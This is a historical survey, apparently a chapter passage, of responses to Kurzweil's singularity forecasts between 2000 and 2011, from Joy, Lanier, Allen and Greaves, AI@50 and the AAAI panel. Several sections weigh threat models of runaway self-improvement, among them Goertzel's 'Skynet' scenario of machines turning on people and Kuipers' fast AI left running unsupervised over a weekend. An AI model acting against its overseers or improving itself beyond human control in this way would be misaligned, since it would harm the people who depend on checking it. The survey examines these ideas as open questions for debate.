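Twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted in an update that none of the three milestones forecast by the exponential trend had appeared. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts a new milestone in 2023, fifteen years later than the exponential had forecast and ten years earlier than the S-curve. Modis still expects change to slow, with the next cluster of milestones around 2050. His dating depends on the same kind of judgement as the older lists. In 2012, when an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged among the milestones, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, but his entry for 2023 is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

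## 2000–2011: how engineers, executives and writers answered

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, gave the first prominent answer to Kurzweil, and he largely agreed with him. Joy had read part of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. In April 2000 he wrote in *Wired* that he had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, but that advances in molecular electronics had changed his mind. By 2030, he thought, manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months, so Joy assumed only that the existing trend would last. He feared self-copying robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines more than intelligence as such, and he asked researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

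From 2000 to 2011, most of the engineers, executives and writers who joined the debate disputed the argument for a singularity. Some objected that software does not improve as hardware does, others that Kurzweil had extended trends beyond the point where they would hold, and others that believers in the singularity wanted it to happen. The first two objections address the evidence, while the third matters only where evidence is lacking and readers have to rely on someone's judgement.

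### Lanier, Holland and the trouble with software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had popularized the term "virtual reality", disputed that faster machines would lead to intelligent ones. In "One Half of a Manifesto", published on the website Edge in 2000, he accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but argued that software was, if anything, getting worse, because programmers used up each gain in speed and memory on larger and slower programs. Large programs are also brittle, so one small error can stop all the code from working. A machine as fast as a brain would still run the same fragile software. Lanier also distrusted the Turing test, because people can make a computer seem intelligent by lowering their own standards.

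In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, Kurzweil replied that emulating the brain would not require much more complex software. In his own field, pattern recognition, a programmer writes a fairly short learning procedure and the system learns the rest from examples. Lanier had also warned of "lock-in", in which early design choices become too hard to change once many programs depend on them. Kurzweil asked why lock-in had not stopped the internet from expanding.

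Lanier's description fitted XCON, whose thousands of hand-written rules needed constant changes, while Kurzweil's fitted the statistical speech recognisers that began at IBM, because their makers improved them mainly by adding recordings and text. Lanier was right about how programs were usually written, but he had not shown that intelligent programs would have to be written that way.

Kurzweil had used speech recognition to try to measure software progress in his 2001 essay. A program that cost $5,000 in 1985 recognized 1,000 words, while one that cost $50 in 2000 recognized 100,000. Words per dollar had grown 10,000-fold in fifteen years, doubling about every thirteen months. But part of that gain came from hardware, since no personal computer of 1985 could have searched 100,000 words quickly enough, and prices also fall when a market grows. In his 2005 book he conceded that software improves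 more slowly and put its doubling time at about six years, compared with one year for hardware. At those rates, hardware would become 17 million times as powerful in 24 years, and software 16 times as productive.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, wanted his colleagues to examine such forecasts rather than dismiss them. In April 2000 he moderated a symposium at Stanford called "Spiritual Robots", whose panel, according to Wikipedia's *Douglas Hofstadter*, included Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy, Kevin Kelly and the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza. Holland, who had invented genetic algorithms, compared AI with fusion power. Physicists had known the principle of fusion for half a century and had built bombs that used it, yet no reactor had produced more energy than it took to heat the fuel. The comparison illustrates the difference between being sure that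 something is possible and knowing how long the engineering will take, which Kurzweil's argument tends to blur. But it is only an analogy, and it doesn't show which parts of AI resemble the unsolved parts of fusion.

### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a site where the Long Now Foundation records public predictions. Each put up $10,000, as *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recounts. The $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

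The two men wrote detailed terms because Turing had left many details unspecified. Three human judges interview one computer and three people in writing, and each judge spends two hours on each candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank has to equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three people.

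These terms are strict, and much harder to meet than those of the five-minute tests that language models passed in 2025. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people and ranked the four at random, it would still fail the ranking test 7 times in 16. Kapor argued that people know the world through their bodies and emotions, so a machine that had only read about life would give itself away under long questioning. Kurzweil based his case on reverse-engineering the brain. The outcome would show whether one machine had acquired a broad ability by a certain date, but not whether progress was accelerating, because steady progress could also produce such a machine by 2029.

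### The Singularity Summits

From 2006 the debate had a regular venue, the Singularity Summit. Hofstadter spoke at the first, at Stanford in May 2006, and doubted that a singularity would come in the foreseeable future. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess without being generally intelligent, but Deep Blue later did so even though it could do nothing else. That result could support either side, because it showed that machines advance faster than experts expect and also that the advance may not mean what the experts had supposed. Decades after the book, in an interview that *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces, he said that change was happening within a few years instead of hundreds, and that this terrified him.

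At the 2007 Summit, Peter Norvig reported that world output per head had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year, a pace that doubles it about every 44 years. He also found no acceleration in life expectancy. The demographers James Oeppen and James Vaupel had likewise reported in 2002 that women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years, in a nearly straight line.

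Kurzweil replied that official statistics undercount the gains from computing, since a thousand dollars buys a much better machine than it did ten years earlier. But the US national accounts had adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s, and an undercount hides acceleration only if the uncounted share keeps growing. On life expectancy, he argued that the trend would change once medicine became an information technology. In 2001 he had written that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. World life expectancy rose by about four years between 2000 and 2011, or about a third of a year annually, so the forecast failed.

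Norvig's figures are evidence against the claim that change in general is accelerating. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that computing is accelerating, because computing was still a small part of the economy. They are not evidence against an intelligence explosion, which would break the trend only after machines could do research.

The strongest industrial support came at the third Summit, in San Jose in October 2008. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, gave a talk that *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), an eyewitness account, lists as "Countdown to Singularity". He had told Intel's developers that August that machines might overtake people at reasoning in the not too distant future. Rattner was very well placed to judge how fast chips would improve, but his position gave him no special knowledge of the software. Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart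 man?*, compared the audience with start-up founders, who hope that their sales graphs will suddenly turn upwards like a hockey stick, a bend that Intel's steady exponential curve does not have.

### The survey in *IEEE Spectrum*

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the singularity with short comments from ten "tech luminaries". According to the blog *Biology in Science Fiction*, only three of them expected a singularity within 70 years.

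| Respondent | Background | Whether and when | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | cognitive scientist | perhaps someday, but not in the next couple of centuries | life and intelligence are far more complex than believers think |
| Jeff Hawkins | founder of Palm Computing and Numenta | never, though machines will surpass people | intelligence depends on experience, and growth runs into limits on resources |
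| John Casti | builder of computer simulations | within 70 years | the idea is sound and only the timing is open |
| T. J. Rodgers | head of the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor | no | there would already be signs of one |
| Eric Hahn | software entrepreneur | within 70 years | better health and education for people would matter more |
| Gordon Bell | computer designer at Microsoft | basically supports the idea, no date | cannot see how one exponential hands over to the next |
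| Steven Pinker | psychologist at Harvard | sees no reason to expect one | processing power does not solve every problem |
| Gordon Moore | co-founder of Intel | unlikely, at least for a long time | human ability includes hands and bodies as well as intellect |
| Jim Fruchterman | pioneer of machines that read print | within 70 years | a major shift in the rate of change is plausible |
| Esther Dyson | technology investor | no date | a singularity from biology interests her more |

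The respondents were famous names from computing, business and psychology, not a sample of any profession, so the count of three in ten has no statistical significance. Their reasons are more informative. Moore, whose law is the most familiar part of the trend, admitted of his scepticism, "I don't know why I feel that way", so his answer is an expert's hunch. Pinker said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it will come, and recalled the jet packs and domed cities of his childhood. This is a fair warning about imagination, but Kurzweil based his case on measured curves.

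Hawkins made the most specific objection, which was to the intelligence explosion. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, possibly quickly, but denied that they could then improve at a runaway pace. He argued that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, and that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially. If each new machine needs a year of experience before it is useful, machines cannot design their successors faster than one generation a year, however clever they are. In Ord's terms, Hawkins was claiming that the generation time does not shrink towards zero. He did not measure that time, but he identified it as the quantity that would need to be measured.

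### The articles by Brooks, Nordmann and others

In IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, explained that he wanted writers who had impressed the magazine's editors on subjects close to the singularity, and that most of them had not publicly taken a side.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, agreed with Kurzweil that engineers should in principle be able to build a machine with human-level intelligence and even consciousness. He reasoned that people are machines themselves. He expected the change to come gradually, not in a single event, and strongly suspected that it would not come before 2030. He did not fear a machine takeover because he expected people to build the new technology into their own bodies in the meantime. Brooks set four goals for general AI: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language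 of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought reaching them might take ten years or a hundred, because it required fundamental breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

Brooks's list is useful evidence because he wrote it in advance and chose abilities that chess computers and expert systems lacked. It also measures transfer, since he wanted all four abilities in one system. His forecast of ten to a hundred years is loose, because it fits both Kurzweil's timetable and most of his critics'.

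Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, denied that technology had accelerated at all. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compared his own life, which began in 1956, with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. In her lifetime, electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer arrived, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. His own generation had mainly seen the spread of computing. Charts of productivity rise steeply from about 1750, but he attributed this to capitalism and its growing markets, which are not the same as technological progress.

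Like Kurzweil's milestones, the comparison is weak because it depends on who chooses the inventions. One reader of the online version replied with a list of dozens of inventions that had changed daily life since about 1957. The figure for child mortality is a real measurement, but mortality cannot fall below zero. After a fall of 80 per cent, even ending child deaths entirely would be a smaller absolute drop than the previous one. Nordmann's case against acceleration is therefore weak, though it does show that a strong impression of acceleration depends on which changes the observer considers.

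Nordmann's case against extrapolation is better. He pointed out that Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it, and that brain science has no such plan. In 2002 people using a brain-machine interface could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann answered that the effort of concentrating limits the user's speed, and that overcoming this limit would take much better knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes.

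Two measurements are consistent with almost any curve. If the twentyfold gain had repeated every four years, the rate would have reached that of speech by about 2013 and more than a million bits a minute by 2020. With linear growth, it would have been about 170 bits a minute in 2020. In 2021 researchers reported that a paralysed man with electrodes in his brain could write 90 characters a minute, or 720 bits at Nordmann's eight bits a letter. That is far above the linear projection and far below both the exponential projection and the rate of ordinary speech.

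*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* similarly objects that Kurzweil's many logarithmic graphs look cherry-picked, because he leaves out plenty of technologies that have not followed his law. This selection weakens the general law of accelerating returns, but it does not affect the record of computing, which his forecasts about AI depend on.

The economist Robin Hanson offered a way to reconcile Norvig's steady growth with a coming break. He estimated that the world economy's output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since industrialization. Growth is steady within each era, so a century without acceleration is to be expected before another jump. If a third jump were as large as the others, the doubling time would fall to weeks or months. The argument makes Norvig's data less damaging to the case for a singularity,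 but two earlier jumps are too few to show that a third will come, or when.

Vinge, who wrote the last article, borrowed a picture from Hanson. The picture comes closer than anything else in the issue to an argument from narrow AI. Tasks that only people can do were once a continent, but by the end of the 1990s the rising water of machine ability had left only an archipelago. Vinge asked whether any island was safe. The picture assumes that when machines master one task, they can master others of equal difficulty without further effort. Up to 2008, however, engineers had to build the programs for chess, speech and medical advice separately, with new work for each.

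### Rapture and wishful thinking

Zorpette's editorial compared the singularity with the rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven at the end of time. Novelists had made the same joke for years, but Zorpette directed it at people who hope to escape death by copying their minds into computers. He noted that the dates they predict for the singularity fall conveniently within their own lifetimes. Asked why a journalist should question Kurzweil, he answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." Kapor has likewise called the idea "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people".

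John Horgan, a science journalist, also used the word "rapture", but he gave reasons for his doubts. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* he admitted that at 54 he would love to believe in the singularity. He accepted an estimate like Kurzweil's that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on a quadrillion connections each handling ten signals a second. But nobody knew the neural code. Some neuroscientists thought that the brain carries information in how often neurons fire, others in the exact timing, and others in groups that fire together. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that much of the computing also happens in other ways inside and between cells, which would make the estimate far too low. In 2011 Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations a second and showed no sign of thought. That also fit Kurzweil's forecast, since he expected the software to lag by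 more than a decade.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the suspicion about motive for forecasters as a group. They examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no tendency for people to place it just before their own expected deaths. However, more than a third of the predictions lay 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. This clustering is a reason to distrust the forecasts, but fear of death probably did not cause it. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045.

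Proving a motive would not change facts such as the price of a computer in 1950, but it would matter where Kurzweil had to use judgement, as in choosing which milestones to plot or estimating when brain scans would yield working programs. The objection also doesn't explain why Joy accepted much the same forecast, since he dreaded it. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, raised the question of motive again after the 2011 Summit. Shermer (2012) joked in *In the Year 9595* that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be", and thought human-level AI was centuries away.

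### Aaronson's distant singularity

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, repeated the rapture joke in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, but wrote that a singularity would break no law of physics and might happen if humanity survived long enough. He doubted that it would come by 2045, or even by 2300, because progress in transport and energy seemed to him to have slowed and people were still failing to solve much simpler problems.

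Aaronson was more original on the claim that the future after a singularity would be incomprehensible. People often say that superhuman minds would be to us as we are to dogs. He replied that, in the theory of computation, very simple machines are limited, but every computer above a certain threshold can simulate every other, given enough time and memory. If minds are computers, people could in principle follow anything a faster mind did, only more slowly. This weakens the strong event-horizon claim only in principle. A person would need 27 years to retrace one day of thought by a mind 10,000 times as fast, and someone who carries out each step by hand may still not understand the whole.

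Aaronson also addressed the common argument that AI must be achievable because nobody has shown why it is not. He thought this argument loses force the further into the future it extends, and asked whether any forecast of the twenty-first century made before 1950 had avoided looking quaint. This is a reason for wide uncertainty, so it counts against confident denials such as Shermer's as much as against Kurzweil's dates.

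### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had founded a brain research institute in 2003, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the most developed objection about software, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves 2011). They thought a singularity might come one day, but only after a very long time. They wrote that Kurzweil's laws are not physical laws, and that they describe past rates of progress and work until they stop working.

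AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build an equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, but discoveries in neuroscience arrive at irregular intervals. Copying a brain would still require knowing how its parts work together. In an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without that knowledge.

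Allen and Greaves attributed the slow pace to what they called the "complexity brake". The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain separately, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. In Ord's growth equation, their brake corresponds to a large β, the exponent for how much harder new ideas become to find.

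They applied the same brake to AI and addressed the narrow successes directly. Chess programs could not use their skill in other games, and a medical program with detailed knowledge of the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Children learn about the world in general first and specialise later, whereas AI researchers had built specialised systems and hoped to combine them into a general one. This accurately described the record up to 2011, and it concerned the transfer of skills between tasks, where the evidence from narrow AI was weakest. They accepted that Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, might point to a way forward.

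Their account of the pace had weaker support. AI Impacts notes that they gave no comparable measures of progress in brain science or AI, so a reader cannot tell whether "slow" means too slow for 2045. They also did not estimate how strong the brake was.

Kurzweil replied to Allen on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He first complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book and had cited only the 2001 essay. On trends, he answered that exact laws can arise from unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the pressure of the gas is predictable, and he thought the same was true of thousands of separate inventions. The analogy works only if the inventions are numerous and largely independent. That is plausible for the price of computing, to which many firms contribute, but less so for a theory of the brain, which may depend on one or two ideas.

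He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43 million-fold gain, faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This disproves the claim that software never improves as hardware does, but it is one exceptional case, in which mathematicians had a precisely defined problem. In chess, hardware and algorithms contributed more equally, and in both cases people found the better algorithms.

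Kurzweil repeated his argument that the genome is too small to specify a brain in which every circuit is unique. This argument leaves out the influence of the environment, which Allen and Greaves had also mentioned. He also pointed to Watson, which had taken its knowledge from 200 million pages of text. This was an improvement on typing in rules by hand, but adapting Watson to a new subject proved laborious. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on an adviser based on Watson and then shelved the project.

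Engineers trained the language models of the 2020s on text, without the detailed brain scan in Kurzweil's main route or the deep scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves had thought indispensable. The outcome was closest to what Kurzweil had told Lanier in 2001, that a fairly simple learning program can replace a complicated hand-written one.

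## 2006–2009: how AI researchers answered

Many of the people who answered Kurzweil in magazines and at the Singularity Summits came from outside AI research. AI researchers gave their own answers over the same years, starting at AI@50, the conference that marked the field's fiftieth anniversary. It took place at Dartmouth College from 13 to 15 July 2006, with more than forty presentations and $200,000 from DARPA. Five attendees of the 1956 workshop came back for it.

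### What the founders expected by 2056

At the conference, the five gave very different forecasts for the next fifty years. John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, expected computers to do more planning and take account of feelings, but still fall short of people. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match the human imagination. Marvin Minsky gave no date. He said significant progress needed a few bright researchers with their own ideas, and he complained that too many good students went into business or law.

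Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, was the most optimistic of the five. He thought really smart machines were not far off and worried mainly about the power they would give to individuals and governments. He told The Dartmouth, the student newspaper, that he expected "a lot of progress in the next few years" (*AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, 2006).

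These five had followed AI's record from its first year, and their forecasts still ranged from soon to never. They disagreed about what remained to be done, which a list of successes doesn't show. James Moor, the philosopher who organised the conference, told The Dartmouth that AI had done some of the hard things early while some easy things remained almost impossible. He said a machine can label a stairway but doesn't think about going up or down.

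Kurzweil also spoke at AI@50, where many disagreed with his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years. On 16 July, at the AAAI Fellows' Symposium, McCarthy headed part of his talk "Kurzweil's blunder", according to the notes by Chao and Aggarwal. The notes do not identify the blunder, but McCarthy then argued that human-level AI would more likely come from individual basic research than from programmes that committees recommend. He wanted an agency to give fellowships to young researchers and guessed that one in twenty would make a breakthrough. If progress depends on a few rare ideas, nobody can predict when it will come by extending a curve of computing power.

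Minsky's view of the pace of progress was nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's. He told the Fellows that he had been disappointed in the course of AI since 1980, and he praised much older programs, such as one by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra word problems. At Dartmouth he criticised researchers for publishing only their successes, and said that AI could not become a science until they also published their failures. The missing failures weaken any argument from the record, because twenty published successes in a decade are stronger evidence of progress if researchers made forty attempts than if they made four hundred, and nobody had counted the attempts.

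The best evidence of transfer at the conference came from statistical methods. Peter Norvig described a program that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. The program required parallel texts but no expert to write rules, which had been the laborious part of building every expert system. Other speakers disputed how far such methods would go. McCarthy still preferred logic, and the psychologist Pat Langley argued that AI would not reach human level unless it returned to studying how people think.

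### The poll of the audience

The organisers also had the audience answer multiple-choice questions by wireless voting device. They never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, whose *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) includes three of the questions from the first day. Two of these offered the same choice of dates. One asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The other asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought.

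| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of intelligence (123 votes) | People understand the brain's architecture well enough (110 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 11–25 years | 2% | 14% |
| 26–50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

On the first question, only 9 of the 123 voters chose a date within 25 years. This is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it appears, because "every aspect" is a much harder standard than his Turing test. The second question was closer to his plan of reverse-engineering the brain, and a quarter of the voters accepted roughly his timetable. The share who answered "never" was 41 per cent on the first question and 14 per cent on the second.

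Someone could consistently believe both that scientists will understand the brain well enough to simulate thought and that no machine will ever have every aspect of intelligence, but they would probably count something beyond thought, such as consciousness, as part of intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser suspected that some voters had read the question that way. AI Impacts, in *AI@50 Survey* (2014), repeats this point and his point that many of the voters were probably students. DARPA had paid for several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to attend.

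In the 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, nearly three in five expected human-level systems within fifty years. Fewer than one in five voters in the 2006 poll expected machines to simulate every aspect of intelligence within fifty years. The questions and the people differed, so the size of the drop means little, but thirty-four more years of narrow successes had evidently not persuaded the field that general AI was close.

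Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012 and 2013 shows how much the wording matters. They asked when there would be an even chance of a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040, and only 4 per cent of the 170 respondents chose "never". Many respondents had attended conferences on general AI and presumably believed in it. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, the median was 2050, still within fifty years of AI@50.

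### McDermott's objections and Goertzel's scenarios

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the most direct exchange over Kurzweil's book. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON), attacked the book's reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Ben Goertzel, who ran a company trying to build general AI, replied the next year. Proulx's (2007) summary of Goertzel's article lists three main objections from McDermott.

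His first objection was that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was on its way. Nobody can prove a forecast, but it is fair to ask for evidence that would look different if Kurzweil were wrong, and neither the milestone chart nor the list of narrow successes provides it. Goertzel did not offer a proof either, because he thought predictions about general AI were too uncertain, and he criticised Kurzweil for giving dates without confidence intervals.

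McDermott's second objection was that even if engineers managed to scan a brain into a computer, they would still not understand human intelligence. A working copy would have human abilities whether or not anyone understood it, so the objection does not rule out human-level AI. It is a stronger objection to going beyond that level, because making the copy cleverer, and not merely faster, requires knowing which changes would help. Kurzweil could answer that a copy in a computer is much easier to study than a living brain, since researchers can stop it, alter one part and run it again from the same state.

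Finally, McDermott thought it unrealistic to expect machines to increase their own abilities without limit. If a machine's first redesign raises its ability from 100 to 140, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the next steps are 160, 170 and 175, and the machine never passes 180. A machine could therefore keep improving itself forever without an explosion. Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, where he judged McDermott's case against self-improving AI inadequate. The dispute depends on how high the limit is. If the first gain were 10,000 instead of 40 and later gains still halved, the limit would be 20,100, and people would hardly care that it existed. Neither the chess record nor any other series of narrow successes shows how large the first gain would be or how fast later gains would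 shrink.

Goertzel proposed that researchers compare several possible futures instead of defending one. His scenarios fall into three broad groups.

| Scenario | What happens to narrow AI |
|---|---|
| Steady incremental progress | it slowly broadens until systems become general, without a sudden break |
| Dead end | it goes on succeeding in one field after another, but general AI never comes |
| Singularity through general AI | researchers build general AI, which then changes the world quickly |

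He divided the singularity group further, according to what the machines do afterwards. In the "Skynet" scenario, named after the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, the machines turn against people. In others, they watch over society or help guide it through the change.

All three groups are consistent with fifty years of narrow successes, so the length of the record could not favour any of them. The first two imply different amounts of transfer, and the evidence on transfer was mixed. Methods had carried over from speech to translation, but expert systems had needed new rules for every subject.

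Goertzel thought general AI could be built without starting from narrow programs or copying the brain. He imagined talking parrots in an online virtual world such as Second Life. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits, a program for learning language from context, and a built-in goal of using words correctly, and thousands of human players would teach it by talking to it. More human-like characters, perhaps babies, would follow. This was Turing's child machine with many teachers instead of one, and Goertzel thought it might reach the human level before anyone could emulate a whole brain. Language models later did learn from an enormous number of people, but through text those people had written, and they did not need a body in a virtual world.

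### The bootstrap fallacy

At AI@50, J. Storrs Hall presented an analysis of attempts to build programs that improve themselves, the part of the record that bears most directly on an intelligence explosion. By then, many researchers had concluded from these attempts that it was a mistake to think a machine could go on improving itself without limit, because every such program had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. They called this mistake the "bootstrap fallacy".

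The evidence went beyond Lenat's Eurisko. In 1958 McCarthy had proposed the Advice Taker, a program meant to learn from experience as well as people do. It led to important work on logic and planning but never showed general learning. The most obvious way for a program to extend its abilities is to write more code. Around 1980 automatic programming was a strong branch of AI, with about 85 pages in a standard handbook, but the field then declined. The computer scientist Lou Steinberg explained to Hall that if a description of a program is much simpler than the program itself, a machine needs arbitrary knowledge of the world to understand the description.

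Sceptics also had two theoretical arguments. The first, like Kelly's comparison with chimpanzees, is that human ability may have a ceiling too. The second is that every usable learner is limited to certain subjects. Any system that learns from examples has to prefer some patterns to others, which specialists call inductive bias. After 2, 4 and 8, a learner that prefers doubling predicts 16, while one that prefers the formula n² − n + 2 predicts 14, and both patterns fit the three examples. A strong preference makes learning fast but fails wherever the preference is wrong, and a weak one leaves too many possibilities to search.

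Hall accepted that the experimental evidence so far supported the sceptics, but asked whether it applied to all possible machines. He used the word "universality" for the level of ability at which a program could improve itself without limit. Solomonoff had shown that an ideal method of prediction can find any regularity in any sequence of symbols. No computer can carry out this method exactly, but nothing seems to prevent ever better approximations, so there is no fixed mathematical limit on learning. Similarly, self-reproduction is possible, since every living cell does it, even though no factory can build a copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had studied self-copying machines to find the same kind of threshold, beyond which machines could build things more complex than themselves.

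Hall's best example was the scientific community. One scientist has a limited memory and lifetime, and assumptions that become hard to give up. The community outlives its members, and when one is wrong another may be right, so over centuries science has gone far beyond what people's inborn ideas about the world allow. He thought this also answered the point about inductive bias, because scientists have different biases and the community can find out which ones work. If engineers could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build many and let them work as scientists do. The intelligence needed for unlimited improvement would then be no higher than human level.

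Hall's example of science shows that a system made of limited minds can keep improving for centuries, which refutes the bootstrap fallacy as a universal rule. It is weaker support for an explosion, because Hall himself described the growth of science as no more than exponential, and part of that growth came from increases in the number of scientists and the money they spent. A community of machines could grow faster, since copying a program is quicker than training a person. But copies of one program share its biases, so the community would lose the variety on which Hall's argument depends unless its builders made the copies different.

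The example also shows why half a century of failure is weaker evidence than it seems. A program will stop improving itself if it is below the threshold, or if there is no threshold at all. The failures therefore show that self-improvement is not easy, and rule out a threshold that the programs of the 1970s and 1980s could have reached. They are little evidence about a machine with the abilities of a research scientist, which nobody had built. A success would have been far stronger evidence than any number of these failures, but narrow AI had not produced one.

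### Whether a takeoff would be slow

Hall thought self-improvement was possible but saw no cause for alarm, because he expected it to start slowly. He estimated that only about ten supercomputers in 2006 were fast enough to run a human-level AI, and that a machine as large as IBM's Blue Gene would roughly equal one ordinary person. Mature, highly optimised software might need only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a hundred to a thousand times fewer than Kurzweil's cautious figure of 10¹⁶, but the first versions would be slow and full of bugs. People also need about ten years to become expert in a field, and a research community needs time to turn a theory into working products.

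He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", so they would not at first work on AI. This was reasonable at the time, because automatic programming was among the weakest branches of the field, but it proved wrong. Programming became one of the first kinds of skilled work in which language models were widely useful. He also thought that the feedback could not run without limit until there were many machines at the level of research scientists.

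Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, had started from a very different estimate of speed. In *What about the Singularity?* (Kuipers 2006), a note from that April, he imagined his laboratory completing a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and going to celebrate without switching off the computers. Electronic circuits are a million to a hundred million times faster than neurons. If the machine thinks a million times as fast as a person, it gets more than 8,200 years of thinking time in the 72 hours until Monday noon.

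At the speed Hall expected for the first machines, the same weekend would give the AI 72 hours of thinking time. Ten years later, if computers had become a thousand times as fast, it would give about eight years. Kuipers knew that fast circuits do not make a fast mind, because the brain does far more things at once than any single computer, but he thought the internet came fairly close to matching it. The danger in his story depends almost entirely on whether he was right about that, but also on how much the machine can find out by thinking alone, since even a very fast mind has to wait for experiments in the physical world.

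Kuipers wrote that on some days his own technologies "scare the daylights out of me". He didn't worry much, because he thought the machine would most likely go mad from boredom over the weekend. This is weak reassurance, because its builders might leave out the human need for stimulation, and they could restart the machine if it did go mad. In his note, he doesn't use the record of narrow AI as evidence for or against the singularity.

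### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built the desert car Stanley; Tom Dietterich, who had criticised the lack of follow-up experiments on Lenat's AM; and Andrew Ng, a machine learning specialist at Stanford. The panel held discussions by email and telephone for several months, and nineteen people met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

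Horvitz and Selman reported the results that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It still wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems, and suggested that researchers explain to the public why scientists were comfortable and why radical outcomes were unlikely.

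Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly described progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace", given the hopes of earlier years. They also saw the number of real applications in use growing at an increasing rate. Kurzweil had told AI researchers in 2006 that AI had spread through the economy in fifteen years, and the panel largely agreed with him on this. But applications can spread quickly because computers have become cheap and older methods have matured, even if research is moving no faster than before. Their spread is therefore poor evidence that progress in machine ability is speeding up.

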